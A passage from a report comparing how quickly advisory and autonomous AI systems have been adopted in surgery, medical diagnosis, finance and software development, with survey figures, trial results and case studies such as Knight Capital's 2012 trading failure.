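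The system uses one network that takes in the video and produces an instruction in words, and another that turns the instruction into movements of the instruments. The instruction normally names the next task, but if something has gone wrong it gives a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. To train the system, the researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some of these, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover. The project page for *SRT-H* has recordings of the clip applier overshooting and the gripper missing the gallbladder, followed by the correction.

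Recovery matters because errors compound. If an operation has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the operation succeeds only 82% of the time unless the robot can repair its own mistakes. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye.

Eight successes are few, however. After $n$ successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that the data cannot exclude with 95% confidence is

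$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After eight operations without a failure, the robot's true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 0.4% of gallbladder removals, and showing that a robot fails no more often than that would take about 750 operations without a failure. The experiment also used gallbladders on a bench, which don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and it left out the rest of the operation, such as separating the organ from the liver. Since a surgeon cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct, a hospital would want far more evidence for a surgical robot than for software that marks a scan.

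Work since then has not closed this gap. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a robot trained to assist a surgeon by following the surgeon's suturing. In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego published results from using humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from pigs. But surgeons guided the robots, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), so they are closer to the da Vinci than to the Johns Hopkins system. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, an earlier robot called STAR sewed bowel by itself in four live pigs and placed its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons. Another review, *From the operating room to the cloud*, describes the evidence for robots that do surgical subtasks on their own as mostly preclinical.

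### Software that reads mammograms

Advisory software got into clinics decades earlier, and its history is a reason not to treat adoption as a sign of quality. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in 1998. The program marked areas that might be cancer, and the radiologist looked at them again and decided. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay extra when radiologists used such software, and payments began in the early 2000s. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

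Computer-aided detection spread faster than the evidence that it helped. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, radiologists called back more healthy women and ordered about 20% more biopsies, but the number of cancers found per thousand women hardly changed.

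Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, then examined about 626,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women both with and without the software. They caught 85.3% of cancers when they used it and 87.3% when they didn't. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught a clearly smaller share with the software, perhaps because an image without marks reassured them. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the software cost more than $400 million a year.

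These were observational studies, and facilities that bought the software may have differed in other ways, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so many mammograms. The software spread because Medicare paid for it and because the radiologist still signed the report, so a clinic took on little new risk. Its mistakes still led to unnecessary biopsies, but few people would have traced that harm to the software because a doctor made the decision.

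Newer mammography AI is much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work for radiologists, with hardly any increase in false alarms. The software also did more than advise. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, but in the trial the software's score alone determined whether a mammogram got one reader or two. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and most of the saved work came from skipping second readings.

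### What doctors use now

In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 66% of US doctors said they used some kind of AI at work, up from 38% a year earlier (*Physician Sentiments Around the Use of AI in Health Care*, 2025). The share has very probably grown since. Much of this use was clerical. About a fifth of the doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and about a fifth, with some overlap, used it for discharge instructions and care plans. Only 12% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. More of the growth came from paperwork that a doctor can check in a minute than from clinical advice.

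The number of approved devices overstates how widely medical AI is used. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them for radiology, and nearly all leave the decision to a clinician. But Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found only two uses of AI with more than 10,000 claims each (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, 2023). One calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, for a cardiologist to interpret, and the other screens for diabetic eye disease with no specialist involved.

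Insurance claims data omit software that hospitals buy without billing for it separately, which includes most tools that sort scans by urgency. Even allowing for this gap, most advisory products had barely spread, much like medical AI that acts.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

The eye-screening claims come mainly from IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore). In April 2018 it became the first AI the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight, so doctors recommend regular checks. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see a specialist or come back in a year. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients in primary care, where it caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared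 91% of the rest.

This software only partly meets the test for acting. A positive result is advice, because nothing happens until the patient visits a specialist. After a negative result, the patient goes home for a year and no doctor looks at the picture. Because the software alone makes that decision, it belongs with systems that act.

Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 claims for this kind of eye screening and 67,000 for the heart-scan software. Part of that difference arose because the heart-scan software had a billing code from 2018 and the eye screening only from 2021. Per month of billing, the eye screening had about 520 claims and the advisory heart-scan software about 1,040, a ratio of two instead of more than four. The two products are for different diseases and have different prices, so a gap of that size is weak evidence about the effect of autonomy.

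The absolute number of screening claims, about 6,200 a year in a country with some 38 million diabetics, is more informative. The database doesn't cover every patient, but even if it had missed nine claims out of ten, the software would have been reaching well under 1% of diabetics five years after authorisation. Computer-aided mammography reached most of its market within ten years of authorisation.

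Lack of benefit cannot explain this. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people in Baltimore to either an AI exam during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, while 22% of those referred completed an eye exam. Part of the explanation is that a clinic has to buy a camera and train somebody to use it, and payment for a short exam may not cover the cost at a small practice. By contrast, a radiologist who bought mammography software in 2003 already had the pictures and the patients, and Medicare paid a supplement for each mammogram.

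### The sedation machine that hospitals did not want

Sedasys failed despite good trial results and regulatory approval. Johnson & Johnson built it to give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, so in the United States an anaesthesia specialist usually gives it. Sedasys monitored oxygen, breathing and heart rate, and repeatedly prompted the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handpiece, to squeeze the handpiece. If the patient stopped responding or oxygen fell, the machine automatically reduced or stopped the drug.

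In *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*, Pambianco and colleagues (2011) randomised 1,000 patients to Sedasys or the usual sedatives. The Sedasys patients had smaller drops in blood oxygen and recovered faster. The FDA had nevertheless rejected the machine in 2010. It approved Sedasys in 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available.

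Sales began in 2014. Press reports put the cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia specialist, but few hospitals adopted it. In March 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling the product, citing poor sales.

The popular explanation for Sedasys's failure is that anaesthesiologists had lobbied hard against it, but the FDA's conditions probably mattered as much. A hospital that has to keep a specialist close by saves less by leaving that specialist out of the room, and many doctors and patients prefer deeper sedation than Sedasys could give. The company was also restructuring the division that sold the machine, and nobody has separated the effects of these causes. Within the range the FDA allowed, Sedasys was safe and capable, but hospitals did not want it on those terms.

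A computer that only suggested a dose would not have threatened anyone's fee. This is a weaker claim than saying that patients distrust machines, which some surveys do find. It suggests that who gains and who loses income, along with liability, trust and reversibility, helps explain why AI that advises has spread faster than AI that acts.

### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has a programme that lets the state suspend its rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 it allowed the start-up Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, excluding painkillers with a risk of abuse. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software can issue them on its own. The state picked an easy case, because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

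A second pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further by letting Nolla Health's AI write new acne prescriptions without the patient seeing a doctor. The AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

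On the four-grade scale, the system acts after approval for 100 patients and then acts alone. It skips the grade in between because a physician who reads a prescription the next day cannot interrupt it. Audits can still catch a pattern of errors before it reaches many people, and a patient can stop using a cream. But by the formula used for the gallbladders, 500 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne, but it would be a poor basis for letting the same software start patients on blood thinners.

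## Finance: trading, credit and payments, where acting systems came early

Finance is the biggest exception to the idea that advice spreads before action. For decades software has bought shares, refused card payments and turned down loan applicants, mostly without a person approving the decision first. Automated investment advice for ordinary people came later and still covers only a small share of their money.

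### Trading

A trading algorithm sends orders to an exchange by itself. Some algorithms only carry out a decision a person has already made, for example by splitting a pension fund's order for a million shares into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Others also choose what to buy and sell. High-frequency trading is the extreme case because it happens within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve an order.

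The New York Stock Exchange began sending orders to its trading floor electronically in 1976. Algorithms took over much of the trading in the 2000s, once exchanges had moved it onto computers.

Electronic trading is not the same as automated trading, because a person who clicks "buy" on a screen is also trading electronically. Gensler (2013), in *Chairman Gary Gensler’s Statement of Support*, put electronic trading at over 91% of the US futures market, which his agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates. The automated share is lower. Two of the agency's researchers, Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, separated automated from manual trades at the exchange group CME:

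| Type of future | Automated share of volume, Nov 2014 to Oct 2016 | Automated share of volume, Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| All (sum of each group's share of the market) | about 65% | about 70% |

Automation was less common in slower kinds of trade. In futures on the S&P 500 share index, algorithms accounted for 77% of ordinary volume but only 32% of spread trades, which combine two or more contracts and have prices that move less.

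Estimates for shares are rougher. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites estimates that algorithms of all kinds handle 60% to 73% of US trading volume and 40% to 50% of European volume. Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* puts high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers, which quote prices to buyers and sellers all day, at close to 45% of US volume in 2025. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading alone at just over half. The estimates differ partly because definitions vary. High-frequency trading has no legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016).

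The advisory version of a trading algorithm is a program that flags an opportunity and leaves the order to a trader. Nobody has counted the trades that start this way, so the adoption lag can't be calculated, but the CME data limit how large their share could be. People placed about 26% of the volume by hand on the electronic platform in the later period. Even if software had suggested every one of those trades, advisory programs would have accounted for far less volume than programs that traded by themselves.

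### Card payments and loans

When a shopper taps a card, a network such as Visa sends a request to the bank that issued the card, and the bank's software approves or declines it in a second or two. The software checks the balance and a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. In 1992, HNC Software released Falcon, a neural network that produces these scores. FICO, the credit-scoring company that later bought HNC, has said that Falcon protects more than 2.6 billion cards.

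Many banks first used these scores to advise staff on which accounts to check. Declining payments on the spot became normal later, so action did follow advice here, but software now makes practically all of these decisions because there are too many for people to make. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*), or about 8,900 a second. Giving each one ten seconds of human attention would take about 390,000 full-time workers.

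Mistakes are also easy to correct. A customer whose bank wrongly declines a payment can usually confirm it by text message and try again, and if the bank wrongly approves one, a chargeback can often return the money.

Automation has spread unevenly across lending. For credit cards and small loans, software reads the application, fetches the applicant's credit record and gives an answer, often in seconds. FICO's general-purpose credit score, introduced in 1989, made this much easier. There is no good public count of automated decisions across all lenders. Upstart, a US company whose models assess personal loans for banks, reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 were fully automated, but it built its business on automation, so its share is probably among the highest.

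In mortgage lending, by contrast, AI-style scoring has mostly remained advisory, even though mortgages are the largest loans that most households take out. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from US lenders, introduced software that assesses applications. It returns a recommendation, and the lender decides. Most of the industry has worked this way ever since. One likely reason is that a bank that misjudges a credit card customer can cut the limit the next month, while a mortgage may run for thirty years. Another is that somebody has to check the property and the applicant's income.

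Lenders had a commercial reason to automate smaller loans. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which the loans approved by an algorithm earned about 10% more profit than those approved by human underwriters, and defaulted about 7% less often. European data protection law limits such decisions when no person is involved, but lenders were automating them long before the law existed.

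### Rules and learning

Much of this software is not AI in the current sense, because programmers wrote its rules by hand. For example, an algorithm that splits up a large order may follow a timetable. If we want to draw conclusions about AI from this comparison, it should also hold for systems that learn from data.

The evidence is weakest for trading. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, surveyed firms in the third quarter of 2025 and published the results in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). Firms reported 836 uses of AI, including ten in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and two in automated investment advice. They classified 5% of all uses as having the "human out of the loop".

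The survey surely misses much of the AI used in trading. Of its 728 responses, 184 came from Portugal and 135 from Malta, but only eight came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-frequency firms are based. ESMA itself refers to the "extended use" of AI in trading algorithms in a February 2026 notice, and XTX Markets, a large London trading firm, runs its business on machine-learning price forecasts. Still, algorithms already did most futures trading before learned models were common, so the early spread of automated trading is mainly evidence about software that follows rules.

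Credit scoring is a mixed case. Statisticians estimate a scorecard's weights from past loans and freeze them, so the system learns once and then follows a formula. Upstart's models are closer to modern AI.

Fraud detection is the strongest example of AI that acted early in finance. It has used neural networks since 1992, and they help decide billions of payments without human approval. But the conditions were unusually favorable for a learned system. Customers report payments they did not make, so the bank learns within weeks whether a fraud score was right, and each error costs little. Few surgical or driving systems get feedback that quickly or with so little harm from errors.

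### Automated investment advisers

Despite their name, most automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, act on their advice. Betterment, one of the earliest, opened in 2010. A new client answers questions about age, goals and appetite for risk, and the software proposes a mix of funds. Once the client accepts and signs a contract that lets the company trade, the software buys the funds. It then rebalances the account without asking again, selling some of what has grown beyond its planned share and buying more of what has fallen below it.

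These services therefore act under the supervision of the company's staff rather than the client, and the staff sometimes step in. On the morning after Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, Betterment suspended trading for more than two hours, and some clients complained that it had not told them.

Robo-advisers remain small. Wealthfront, one of the largest independent firms, disclosed $88 billion of client assets when it filed to go public in 2025, and about half of that was in cash accounts. Estimates for the whole US industry reach roughly a trillion dollars, but only when they count services such as Vanguard's that pair the software with human advisers. US households own more than $100 trillion of financial assets, so even with those services included, robo-advisers manage only around 1% of the total after fifteen years.

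Financial Engines sold both advice and account management using the same technology, which allows a closer comparison of advising with acting. The economist William Sharpe co-founded the company in 1996 to advise people on their workplace retirement accounts. Its first product recommended changes that savers had to make themselves. In 2004 it added a service that managed the account for them, and when a private equity firm bought the company in 2018, the managed accounts held well over $100 billion and brought in most of its revenue. Most people who wanted help with a retirement account seem to have wanted someone else to manage it.

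### The duty attached to advice

Investment law can be harder on systems that leave the decision to a person, whereas the law in most of the cases so far has been easier on them. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first, which includes learning enough about the client to give suitable advice and disclosing conflicts of interest. A broker that only places the order a customer has chosen owes much less. In the EU, a firm must assess whether a personal recommendation suits the customer, but it needs no such assessment to carry out an order for ordinary shares at the customer's own initiative.

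The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, confirmed in 2017 guidance that robo-advisers have the same duties as human advisers. Using software therefore doesn't lower a firm's legal costs, and the fees from an account of a few thousand dollars have to cover the questionnaire, the disclosures and the compliance staff.

A robo-adviser that trades for its clients owes them the duty too, because the law puts the burden on judging what a particular person should do with their money, whether the firm then advises or acts. A firm that trades with its own capital makes no such judgement, and neither does a publisher that sends every subscriber the same newsletter of tips. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that such a publisher is not an investment adviser under the Act.

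Target-date funds show how much money can be invested automatically without a duty to assess each saver. A saver picks the fund for the year they expect to retire, and the fund then acts for decades, moving from shares to bonds on a fixed schedule as that year approaches. These funds held about $4 trillion in the United States at the end of 2024, several times the highest estimate for robo-advisers. But a 2006 law also encouraged employers to make them the default for staff who chose nothing, and that may explain more of their growth than the absence of a duty.

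Britain's financial regulator considers the burden real, and in 2025 it finalised rules for "targeted support", which let firms suggest products to groups of similar customers without giving each one full personal advice. Fewer than one in ten UK adults pay for regulated financial advice in a given year.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure of an automated trading system happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC describes it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

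1. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, Power Peg. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order, and did not test the function again.
2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked.
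3. On 1 August, from about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails to Knight staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused switch reached the eighth server and woke up Power Peg. It kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled the orders.
5. Senior staff saw a huge position building up but could not tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool could not block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg there as well.
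6. After about 45 minutes Knight stopped the orders. From 212 customer orders, the program had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. It needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the following year.

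The program had no learned component and did what its code specified. People were supervising it and could intervene, but they had no reliable picture of what was happening and no procedure for disconnecting it, and their attempt to help made things worse. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its systems began quoting prices from leftover test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems needed better controls.

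Knight paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC (2013). Regulators did not pull automated traders out of the market, the way California later pulled Cruise's cars off its roads, and the automated share of futures trading kept rising. One likely reason is that Knight took most of the loss. Other investors were also affected. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

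### What regulators require

The main US safeguard already existed when Knight failed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the market if it looks like an error or a duplicate, or if it would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's penalty was the first under the rule.

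Firms must also be able to halt a system. EU law requires a "kill" function that cancels all of an algorithm's outstanding orders at once. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that a system's own abnormal behaviour should trigger the halt, which would have spared Knight's staff from diagnosing the fault first. US exchanges also pause trading in a stock whose price moves too far too quickly, and stop the whole market for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

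Cancelling mistaken trades is the last resort, and regulators limit it because the other side of each trade may have acted in good faith. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges and regulators cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. In Knight's case, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by 30% or more, and the firm's other trades stood.

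ESMA tightened Europe's expectations for testing in guidance it issued in February 2026. Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change and show that their systems can withstand twice the volume of messages or trades of the previous six months, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Knight's 2012 update would have counted as a material change.

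Hardly any of these safeguards involve a person approving a trade. They let the software act within limits that other software enforces.

### Agents that trade and pay

AI agents have not yet taken on much of this authority. In trading, most of their work still looks like advice. Anthropic (2026) found that between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of the work developers sent to its Claude models, but the typical tasks were watching markets, proposing investments and keeping traders informed. In ESMA's survey, 17% of the AI uses involved agents, and firms reported no human in the loop for about a tenth of those, or roughly 14 uses across all responding firms, some still in development.

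Payments have moved further, at least on paper. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting US users buy from some shops inside ChatGPT, with the user confirming each order. The same month, Google published a protocol that lets a shopper approve either a particular basket or a set of conditions under which an agent may buy. A year later Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a person can give to an agent to use without a check before each purchase, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). The cardholder can cap spending, restrict the retailers or choose to approve each purchase. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, goes as far as the checkout, where the user approves the purchase.

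Mastercard also keeps a record of what the cardholder authorised the agent to buy. When Fortune asked who would pay if an agent went beyond those instructions, the company cited this record but did not say who.

Agents still account for a tiny share of payments. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents were behind 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase was about half the usual size. The research counted purchases that agents "mediated", which may include many where the shopper pressed the final button. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agent payments would remain "very small" beside the rest of its business over the following year. In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), he says people are using AI to shop but not yet giving it control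 of the payment.

Surveys also suggest that many consumers are reluctant to let AI spend their money, although the companies behind the surveys sell payment services. In a Visa survey of 2,065 US consumers, 72% had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted generative AI to pay for them (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). When the question named Visa as the company managing the payments, 61% said they would trust it. Sataua cites a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers in which 7% would let an assistant buy without approval, even under conditions they had set in advance.

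Shoppers have some reason to be careful about letting AI buy for them. In November Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who had not said exactly what they wanted. A model had to find out what the customer needed, and buy nothing if nothing fitted. The models failed 42.8% of attempts, and the best model failed about 18%. A person reading the recommendation would catch many of these mistakes before paying. Visa expects automatic payment of business invoices to be among the first agent payments to catch on. With an invoice, the buyer has already chosen the product, and the software can often check the amount against an order.

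## Software: from code suggestions to agents that write and run code

Software developers have handed far more work to AI agents than shoppers or investors have. In 2021 the best AI tools for programmers could finish a line or a short function. By the summer of 2026 most professional developers were using agents that edit files, run programs and submit finished changes. Advice still came first, by a little over two years, but for most of that time there were no agents that ordinary developers could use.

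### From completing lines to submitting changes

Code editors have suggested the names of commands since the 1990s. In June 2021, GitHub, a Microsoft company where developers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, which used a language model to predict the next lines of code from what the developer had already written. Copilot displayed these lines in grey, and the developer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing to ignore them.

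Pressing that key inserts the text, so strictly speaking Copilot already acted after approval. But it could not run the code, and it had no setting that let it work unattended. It was closer to a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, so this report counts it as advice.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a small program from a description or explain an error message. The developer copied the code into the project, ran it and pasted any error back into the chat, so a person still made every change.

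That began to change in 2024. Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, drafted edits across several files at once for the developer to accept or reject. In March the start-up Cognition showed Devin, an agent that could write and run code on its own remote computer, though few people could use it at first.

Agents reached ordinary developers in 2025. In February Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine, and GitHub previewed an agent mode for Copilot. In May OpenAI and GitHub launched agents that work on assigned tasks on a remote computer and submit the results for review.

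| Kind of tool | Who carries out the change | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion (from 2021) | The developer, who accepts the text and runs it | Recommends |
| Chat (from 2022) | The developer, who copies the code across | Recommends |
| Editor that drafts changes to files (from 2024) | The tool, once the developer accepts | Acts after approval |
| Agent on the developer's machine (from 2025) | The agent, asking before each step or, if the developer allows it, without asking | Acts after approval or under supervision |
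| Agent on a remote machine (from 2024, widely from 2025) | The agent in its own copy of the code, and a person in the shared version | Acts alone in the copy, after approval in the shared version |

An agent that runs code can check whether the code works. If a test fails, it can read the error and try again before the developer sees anything. This is useful because AI-written code is often nearly correct. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. The agent is therefore a better product than the chat window, much as an automatic brake prevents more crashes than a warning does.

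### How fast agents spread

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2025 survey also asked about agents, and 31% of respondents used them at work. By late April 2026 that share was 59%, according to *Agents on a leash*, which reports a smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people.

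JetBrains, which sells programming tools including its own agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In January, the company had found 22% using them (JetBrains, 2026).

| Date | Survey | Any AI tool | Agents | Agents daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
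| 2023 | Stack Overflow | 44% | – | – |
| 2024 | Stack Overflow | 62% | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | Stack Overflow | 79% | 31% | 14% |
| January 2026 | JetBrains | 90% | 22% | – |
| April 2026 | Stack Overflow | – | 59% | 37% |
| May–July 2026 | JetBrains | – | 90% (at least weekly) | 68% |

Claude Code grew fastest. According to JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), about 3% of developers used it at work in spring 2025 and 18% in January 2026. By that summer, 39% did. Copilot use fell from 29% to 21% in the year to that summer, while use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, rose from 3% in January to 16%.

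Copilot's decline doesn't show that action is replacing advice, because Copilot has had an agent mode since 2025 and many people use it as an agent. The share of code that agents write is a better measure. In the summer survey, developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced at work the previous month, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, JetBrains, 2026). These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges such as 21% to 40% and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled down to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. Either way, agents now write more code than people write with AI assistance.

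Developers differ a lot in how much they use agents. About 22% generated more than four fifths of their code with agents. That share was roughly a third in China, Japan and South Korea, and 16% in Europe. Developers who mainly write C and C++, the languages of operating systems and embedded devices, still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

Stack Overflow's April post is probably wrong that the share of people who use only non-autonomous AI fell from 37% in 2025 to 16%. In the published 2025 results, 13.8% used AI only for autocomplete and similar help, and 37.9% had no plans to use agents. The post seems to have swapped the two labels.

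The share of people using AI without agents still fell sharply. In 2025, 79% of respondents used AI tools and 31% used agents, so roughly 48% used AI without agents. By April 2026, 16% did, while 59% used agents. This is the clearest evidence that tools that act overtook tools that advise.

Coding agents have not replaced AI that advises, though. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users surveyed used coding agents and 63% used chatbots, so evidently many used both.

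### A lag of about 28 months

The Stack Overflow surveys let us estimate how far agents lag behind advisory tools in reaching 50% of developers. Use of any AI tool is a fair proxy for use of advisory tools in 2023, when nearly all AI tools only completed lines of code or chatted. It rose from 44% in the 2023 survey to 62% in the 2024 survey. Assuming linear growth, it passed 50% a third of the way between the two surveys, in about September 2023.

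Agent use rose from 31% in June 2025 to 59% in late April 2026. It passed 50% about two thirds of the way through that period, in January 2026, which gives a lag of about 28 months. Sampling error on 1,100 answers is about plus or minus three points, which would move the date by less than a month. Differences in who answered could move it further. By JetBrains' figures, agent use passed 50% in about March 2026.

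The formula given earlier splits the lag into the gap between launches and the difference in speed afterwards. GitHub began selling Copilot to individuals in June 2022, 15 months before AI tools reached half of developers. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, 11 months before agents did. The launches were 32 months apart, so in months

$$L(50) = 32 + (11 - 15) = 28.$$

On these dates, agents spread slightly faster than the assistants had, and the whole lag came from the wait for a product. If Devin's unveiling in March 2024 counts as the launch instead, the gap between launches is 21 months, and agents took seven months longer to spread than assistants did. The later launch date seems fairer, since hardly anyone could use Devin in its first months.

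AI that advises probably also helped coding agents spread faster, as shared cameras may have done for lane keeping. By 2025 most developers already had an AI subscription and knew how to describe a task to a model, and Copilot's customers got an agent inside a tool they had already installed.

The lag looks shorter for daily use. In mid-2025, 51% of the professional developers in Stack Overflow's survey used AI tools daily. In the summer of 2026, JetBrains found 68% using agents daily. This comparison suggests a lag of a year at most, but the two surveys disagree on other points.

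### Why the two surveys disagree

Stack Overflow's 59% and JetBrains' 90% come from surveys only weeks apart. Adoption was rising quickly, but that cannot explain 31 points.

Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of an agent. In 2025 Stack Overflow defined agents as autonomous software that operates "with minimal to no direct human intervention", so a developer who approves every command could reasonably have said they didn't use agents. JetBrains counted anyone who used a coding agent weekly "in one form or another", on their own machine or in the cloud.

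JetBrains' own results also suggest that the wording of the question affects reported agent use. The figure rose by 68 points between January and the summer, while Claude Code gained 21 points, Codex gained 13 and Cursor lost six. Growth in these leading products is too small to explain the jump, so the January question must have covered a narrower kind of use.

The companies also survey different people. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Those visitors may be slower than average to adopt agents, because developers who get their answers from AI have less reason to visit. The April survey also included students, academic researchers and executives.

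JetBrains recruited for its January survey mainly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI and, in China, through the platform Zhihu. It set quotas by region and weighted the answers by coding experience and familiarity with its products. This method is more careful than an open invitation, but people who click on an advertisement about developer tools are not a random sample.

A weekly user may also use agents very little. JetBrains classed 23% of developers as manual coders, who write about three quarters of their code by hand and leave roughly a tenth to agents. Since only 10% of developers don't use agents weekly, at least 13% use them weekly but still write most of their code by hand. The 90% is best read as the share of developers who use agents weekly, and the 59% as the share who work with something they would call autonomous.

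### What developers still keep for themselves

Most developers give agents much less freedom than the products allow. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. On the scale used here, the typical coding agent acts after approval or under supervision. Still, up to 37% of developers use autopilot at least some of the time, whereas few surgeons ever let a robot cut on its own.

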